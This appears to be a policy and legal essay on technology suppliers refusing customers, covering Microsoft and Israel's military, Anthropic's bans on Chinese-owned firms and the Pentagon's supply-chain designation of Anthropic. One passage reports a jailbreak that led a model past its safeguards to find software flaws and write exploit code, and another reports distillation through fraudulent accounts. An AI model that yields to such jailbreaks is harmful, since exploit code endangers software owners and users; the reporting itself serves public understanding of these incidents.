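An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the move had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports. The early transfer makes this believable, though an official would probably have said it anyway. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

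Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid who had lost his job at Microsoft after the protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but pointed out that most of the military's contract was untouched. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the defence ministry remains a customer for software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and gave employees an anonymous way to report misuse.

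The break widened over the following months, partly because the customer chose to leave. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published in May 2026, reported that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Both sides still wanted to renew Microsoft's contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale. The controversy was one reason for the move. Another was that the state had been encouraging its agencies to switch to Amazon and Google, which had won Israel's main government cloud contract, Nimbus, in 2021.

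Globes adds that Amazon and Google are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. If so, the Israeli military has moved its work to suppliers with less freedom to refuse it. Other large customers could ask for the same protection in their contracts. In August 2026, campaigners were still asking Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military.

### Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies

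Anthropic already prohibited people in China from using its models, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in a country it does not serve. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) gives national security as the reason, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also feared that these companies would use Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

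The decision seems to have come from Anthropic's leadership rather than from staff or campaigners. An executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so the loss was probably a few percent of that.

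Many of the barred customers kept using Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a single busy programmer might produce, so each account would have looked ordinary.

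Established companies also found ways around the rule. Ant Financial and ByteDance were getting access through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or software that disguises a user's location, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a thriving trade for individuals on shopping apps such as Taobao, even though Anthropic asks new users for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address.

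Anthropic's enforcement also put off some users. Reports emerged in 2026 that its programming tool, Claude Code, had contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic called this an experiment against account abuse and distillation and said it had since introduced stronger safeguards. Alibaba then told its employees to stop using Claude Code, which partly enforced Anthropic's ban.

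Customers who did give up Claude had alternatives. Fortune (2026) described the latest Chinese models that July as cheaper and "good enough". They included models from Zhipu and from Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic had accused. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had covertly used Anthropic's Fable to build its K3 model. Beijing calls accusations of illicit distillation "groundless". If the allegation is true, Moonshot used a product it was barred from using to help build a substitute, whereas a prison could not use pentobarbital to make a replacement drug.

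### Campaigns aimed at AI's suppliers

Several campaigns in 2026 put pressure on compute providers, but they sought limits on data centre construction rather than end-use restrictions. Greenpeace International's *Break Free from Big Tech* is a petition for a freeze on new "mega data centres". Organisers of the *Unplug AI Week of Action* planned rallies that September outside the New York offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They wanted politicians to halt data centre construction and regulate AI.

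Some of the pressure comes from inside Amazon, a major compute provider. More than 1,000 employees are campaigning to slow its construction of AI data centres, according to *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report of 22 November. Three Amazon software engineers took their case to Seattle's city council in June. The group objects to the effects on jobs, power, water and Amazon's climate goals. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he expects AI to shrink the company's workforce. This gives employees a reason to protest, but it also makes their threats to resign less worrying to him.

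These campaigners want fewer data centres for everybody, and are not asking Amazon to drop Anthropic while keeping its weather forecasting customers. If they succeeded, frontier training would probably slow because compute would be scarcer, whether or not any supplier considered it dangerous. Their strongest arguments are about electricity bills and pollution, which affect people who may have no opinion on frontier AI.

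Campaigns over particular uses of AI have had mixed results. Google's employees failed to stop its Pentagon contract in 2026. OpenAI faced both staff protests and customer boycotts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and the company revised the terms but did not cancel it.

### How much the suppliers gave up

Google and Microsoft each stopped particular work for a military customer but kept selling, or trying to sell, to the same government. Amazon also objected to a particular use, but in practice it cut off the customer entirely. Anthropic's restriction was the broadest because it applied to an entire class of companies, regardless of how they wanted to use Claude.

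None of the four suppliers is known to have cut off any one customer that was central to its revenue. Maven was worth $9 million when Google decided to leave, and Parler was worth a few million dollars a year to Amazon. Microsoft has not published what the Israeli unit paid, but it kept the ministry's wider business. Anthropic gave up the most relative to its size, though its loss came from many customers. By comparison, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than 2,500 times what Parler would have paid Amazon in a year.

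These suppliers could also justify their refusals more easily than a supplier that refused a frontier developer could. Amazon and Microsoft could each cite a breach of terms the customer had accepted, and Anthropic could cite a hostile government. Training a model is an ordinary use of rented chips, so a provider that refused on safety grounds would have to write a new rule and explain why it applied to one developer but not to its own researchers.

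Parler suffered the longest interruption, but its case was unusual because it had little more than a day's notice and several suppliers dropped it at almost the same time. The Pentagon had nine months' notice and kept the algorithms, while Unit 8200 learned from a newspaper that it might need to move. A sudden refusal by several cloud companies would probably hurt a frontier developer more than it hurt Parler, because no small host could take over the work. But Amazon was able to cut Parler off so quickly partly because Amazon had little to lose. A cloud company with billions of dollars at stake would probably negotiate for months first, giving the developer time to arrange another supplier.

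## How governments can forbid, punish or compel a refusal

The American government did not force Google to stay on Project Maven or Amazon to keep hosting Parler. But a government can order a supplier to withhold a product, punish it for withholding one, or compel it to sell.

European governments used export rules to forbid some sales of drugs for executions, but governments in the United States did little to forbid or punish drug makers' refusals. Neither the courts nor President Trump's 2025 order to secure drugs for the states made a manufacturer sell. Ohio's governor postponed executions because he feared the state's patients would lose access to medicines. States probably held back partly because their hospitals needed medicines from companies such as Pfizer.

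AI companies have had less freedom. Between February and June 2026, the federal government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the military's terms, punished it for refusing, and then ordered it to withhold two newer models.

### Export controls and customer checks

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department bar the supply of American technology by destination, end use or type of user, including by nationality (Chavez, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, 2026). Someone who wilfully breaks these rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

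Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the department at first presumed it would refuse applications. In January 2026 it began to judge applications case by case for some chips below the very best, such as Nvidia's H200. The change seems to have revived little trade so far, since Nvidia's November forecast still assumed no data centre sales to China.

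The department can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that officials have used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China.

Ordering suppliers to refuse has advantages over persuading them. An order can bind every American seller at once, so no company loses the customer to a domestic rival, and no chief executive has to justify the decision to shareholders. But the government picks the targets, and it has used chip controls to hold back foreign competitors while American frontier developers buy as much as they can. It has also promised supply to some buyers. Chavez reports that officials called their assurance of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", provided the country keeps to agreed security terms.

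Fewer rules govern renting out compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. It had not become a final rule when President Biden left office a year later, and researchers were still proposing such know-your-customer checks in 2026. Export law is also hard to apply to cloud computing, because a foreign customer can use a chip in Texas without anyone shipping it abroad.

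### The June 2026 directive

Hosted models raise the same difficulty, but the Commerce Department tried anyway. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations working on computer security. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hackers.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,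 so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its older models online.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but the letter gave no details of the danger. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that the same standard, if applied to every developer, would essentially halt new releases.

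Lawyers doubted that the directive had a sound legal basis. It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called it odd that the department had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export law because it restricted the mere use of a model. Members of Congress asked in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the statute requires for newly controlled technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

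The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power to test them.

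The directive affected other companies too. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials, and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew the lesson that it is "never a good idea to have one option". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers to develop. Prisons likewise looked for other sources of pentobarbital.

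A model host can withdraw a product from a huge number of users within hours. But Anthropic could not do this selectively, so it also cut off American users the directive did not cover, including the National Security Agency. The directive restricted only the use of two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Four months earlier, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had complained that Anthropic was withholding too much. It used Claude widely under a $200 million contract. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and attack it without a human decision.

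In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that wording. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help move the military's work to another supplier.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. Both made their announcements on social media without citing any legal authority, according to the client note *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Formal letters dated 3 March followed, and Anthropic became the first American company to receive the designation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic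 Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Hegseth went much further than the letters when he announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called this a potential death sentence, because Anthropic depends on Amazon for cloud services and on Nvidia for chips, and both sell to the military. Hegseth was in effect trying to punish Anthropic's refusal by organising the kind of supplier refusal that some campaigners want.

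The cloud companies neither carried out the ban nor publicly fought it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept Claude on their clouds, and when Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic arranged to restore it on all three. Duffy complained in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Amazon, Google and the big defence contractors had said almost nothing, and that several contractors were already switching to other AI suppliers. The cloud companies had good commercial reasons to wait, since Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and many lawyers thought no statute allowed so broad a ban.

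### How the Defense Production Act works

The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its two restrictions, as Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, recounts. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of the powers it grants periodically.

The act lets the president require a company to put orders he considers necessary for national defence ahead of its other business. He can also make a company accept such an order if he finds the company capable of filling it, and can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Officials attach a priority rating to a contract, and the company must schedule that work first and pass the rating on to its suppliers when it buys what it needs for the job. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or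 both. The act shields a company from damages if filling a rated order makes it break another contract.

In January 2001, Presidents Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used these powers to make natural gas companies keep supplying PG&E, a California utility that the companies feared could not pay its bills.

The gas companies had to deliver their ordinary product, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply Claude on terms it had never offered. The regulations let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The government could have replied that the terms-of-sale exception protects terms such as price and payment, not a seller's views on warfare. No court has settled this, because the Pentagon chose the supply chain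 designation instead. The Pentagon's two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too important to do without and the other that it was too risky to use.

A cloud company or chip maker that refused a frontier developer would have a weaker defence than Anthropic's, because compute is a standard product and the developer would be asking for what other customers buy. If the Pentagon gave the developer a rated contract, the developer could pass the rating on to a cloud company when ordering compute for that work, and the cloud company would generally have to accept. An administration that wanted frontier training to continue could therefore undo a refusal that campaigners had spent years securing. States could not easily use the act to get execution drugs, because carrying out a death sentence is not national defence, even under the act's broad definition.

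### Two designations, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider government ban in March, and on 27 August she barred them permanently. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin saw no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

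The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. It concerned a 2018 law on the security of government technology. Under that law, the head of an agency must find in writing, before excluding a supplier, that exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. According to the court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), such a risk exists if someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

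The judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made officials wonder whether the software might stop working. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour in every new version, and the military could not keep using an old one forever.

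Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises her view that the words around "manipulate" describe hostile and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the government had an obvious, less intrusive option, which was not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could cut off Claude entirely rather than examine every contractor's use of it. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the law requires considering whether a narrower step would be enough, and a contractor that uses Claude for a task unrelated to weapons or surveillance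 may pose little risk of the kind the Pentagon described.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The Washington majority accepted that the company's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the other, narrower statute, so both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but it cannot enforce the measures that Lin struck down.

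On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

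If the ruling survives, suppliers that keep technical control of a product will run a legal risk that drug makers did not. Lundbeck had no control over a vial once a prison had it, but Anthropic can change how Claude behaves. The majority treated that ability, combined with Anthropic's refusal, as a danger to the buyer. A cloud company that reserved the right to cut off an agency's AI supplier might face the same argument, because the cutoff could also stop the agency from using a product.

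### When officials lean on a supplier

American law limits how officials may use a supplier against someone else. The National Rifle Association alleged in a lawsuit that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, pressured the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. It said she told Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

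Officials may criticise an organisation and urge companies to stop dealing with it, but they may not threaten a company in order to punish or suppress the organisation's speech. Courts ask whether a reasonable listener would have understood the official's message, in context, as a threat of government action. They consider the official's power over the company, the wording and tone, any mention of consequences, and how the company reacted. An organisation that proves such a threat may still receive no damages. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges granted Vullo immunity from damages in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

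Suppose a regulator told Amazon, Microsoft and Google to stop serving a frontier developer or face investigations. The developer would have a strong claim under *Vullo* if the regulator wanted to silence its political statements. The case would help much less if the regulator feared what the developer's next model could do, because the regulator would then be targeting an activity rather than an opinion. The developer might reply that a model's answers are speech, a question American courts have not settled. Hegseth's order to military contractors resembles the first situation if Lin is right about his motive, but is closer to a contract dispute if the Washington majority is right.

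*Vullo* doesn't restrain campaigners, since the First Amendment binds only the government, so a group like Reprieve would be free to publicly shame a cloud company. Even Thomas DiNapoli, a New York state official, could probably have pressed Akorn and Pfizer under this test, because he approached them as a shareholder, had no regulatory power over them, and wanted to stop a use of their drugs rather than anyone's speech.

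### Refusing together

A company that acts alone is usually free to choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a manufacturer's "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". A monopolist has slightly less freedom, because courts have occasionally ruled against monopolists that cut off a competitor to protect their monopoly. That could matter if a dominant company withheld compute from a rival AI developer, but it would matter less for Nvidia, which mostly sells to frontier developers and does not compete with them.

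Competitors who agree on a refusal face much greater legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts use the term "group boycott" for an agreement among companies not to deal with someone. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a court may condemn a boycott without studying its effects in detail if two conditions are met. The companies must have market power or control something a rival needs to compete, and they must have no plausible argument that the boycott makes the market work better. In other cases, the court weighs the boycott's harm to competition against any benefit to it.

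An agreement by Amazon, Microsoft and Google not to rent compute to OpenAI would come close to meeting the strict version of the test. The three companies dominate the market for advanced cloud compute, and they build rival models or own shares in OpenAI's competitors. They would no doubt argue that the agreement was needed for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The cloud companies might argue that the danger in their case is far greater, but they would still be relying on a kind of defence that the Supreme Court has rejected.

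A political motive would not necessarily protect the companies either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that black residents of a Mississippi county had a First Amendment right to boycott white merchants in support of civil rights. But in 1990 it refused similar protection to Washington lawyers who stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Cloud companies that boycotted a competing developer would look more like the lawyers.

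Several companies may lawfully make the same decision as long as they have not agreed to do so, even if each knows what the others have done. Amazon told Congress that it had not been in contact with Apple or Google before it suspended Parler, which would help it defend against a claim of collusion. The drug makers likewise announced their controls one at a time over several years. Cloud companies that wanted to restrict frontier training would be safest if each wrote its own policy, for its own reasons, without asking what its competitors planned.

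Companies can work together to lobby for a law or help write technical standards. Anthropic, for example, is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Agreeing on how to measure a danger is much safer legally than agreeing on which customers to cut off because of it. The government can also remove the antitrust problem. A valid order to withhold supply would replace the agreement with a legal duty, and the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that officials sponsor and supervise for national defence. A joint refusal is therefore most practical when the government already wants one, although campaigners would then have the least need for it.

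### Who should decide

One objection to both refusals is that they let a company override a policy the public has lawfully chosen. Judge Kopf gave this objection weight when he ruled against Fresenius Kabi in Nebraska. In the Pentagon's case, the argument is that an elected government and its laws should determine how the military uses AI, rather than Dario Amodei, whom nobody elected.

Some people who sympathise with Anthropic share this worry. Duffy writes that a company's terms of service "cannot and should not" set the legal limits on AI in war, because that is Congress's job. Alais argues that protection against surveillance is not a right if it depends on a chief executive's conscience, since another executive may decide differently. Both want binding rules that would make Anthropic's refusal less important, and neither thinks the answer is to make the company obey.

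The usual reply is that sellers have no duty to sell. Chatham House points out that restrictions on how customers use a technology are extremely common, and a buyer who dislikes them can look for another supplier. The Pentagon did so within hours. On this view, Anthropic declined to take part in the policy but did not override it, since the policy went ahead without the company. Justice Sotomayor took much the same view of the drug makers in her *Glossip* dissent.

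That reply is convincing when the buyer can buy elsewhere, but less so as the number of sellers shrinks. A single drug maker could refuse as a matter of conscience, and states could work around it. If the few companies that control most advanced compute all refused frontier developers, they would be deciding for the whole country whether a legal industry could continue. Many people would want a vote on that, including some who think frontier training is too dangerous. But the same companies already decide, without any vote, to build and sell as much compute as they can, and it is hard to see why refusing would be any less democratic.

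Legislatures could settle much of this openly by passing laws. In 2021, Texas passed laws denying many public contracts to companies that boycott oil and gas producers or gun makers. Congress could also forbid the military uses that Anthropic refused, or set the conditions under which officials may order a model offline. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. When the Pentagon's deadline arrived in February, lawmakers had done little more than send a letter. Four senators from both parties sent it as the negotiations were about to end, asking the two sides to keep talking.
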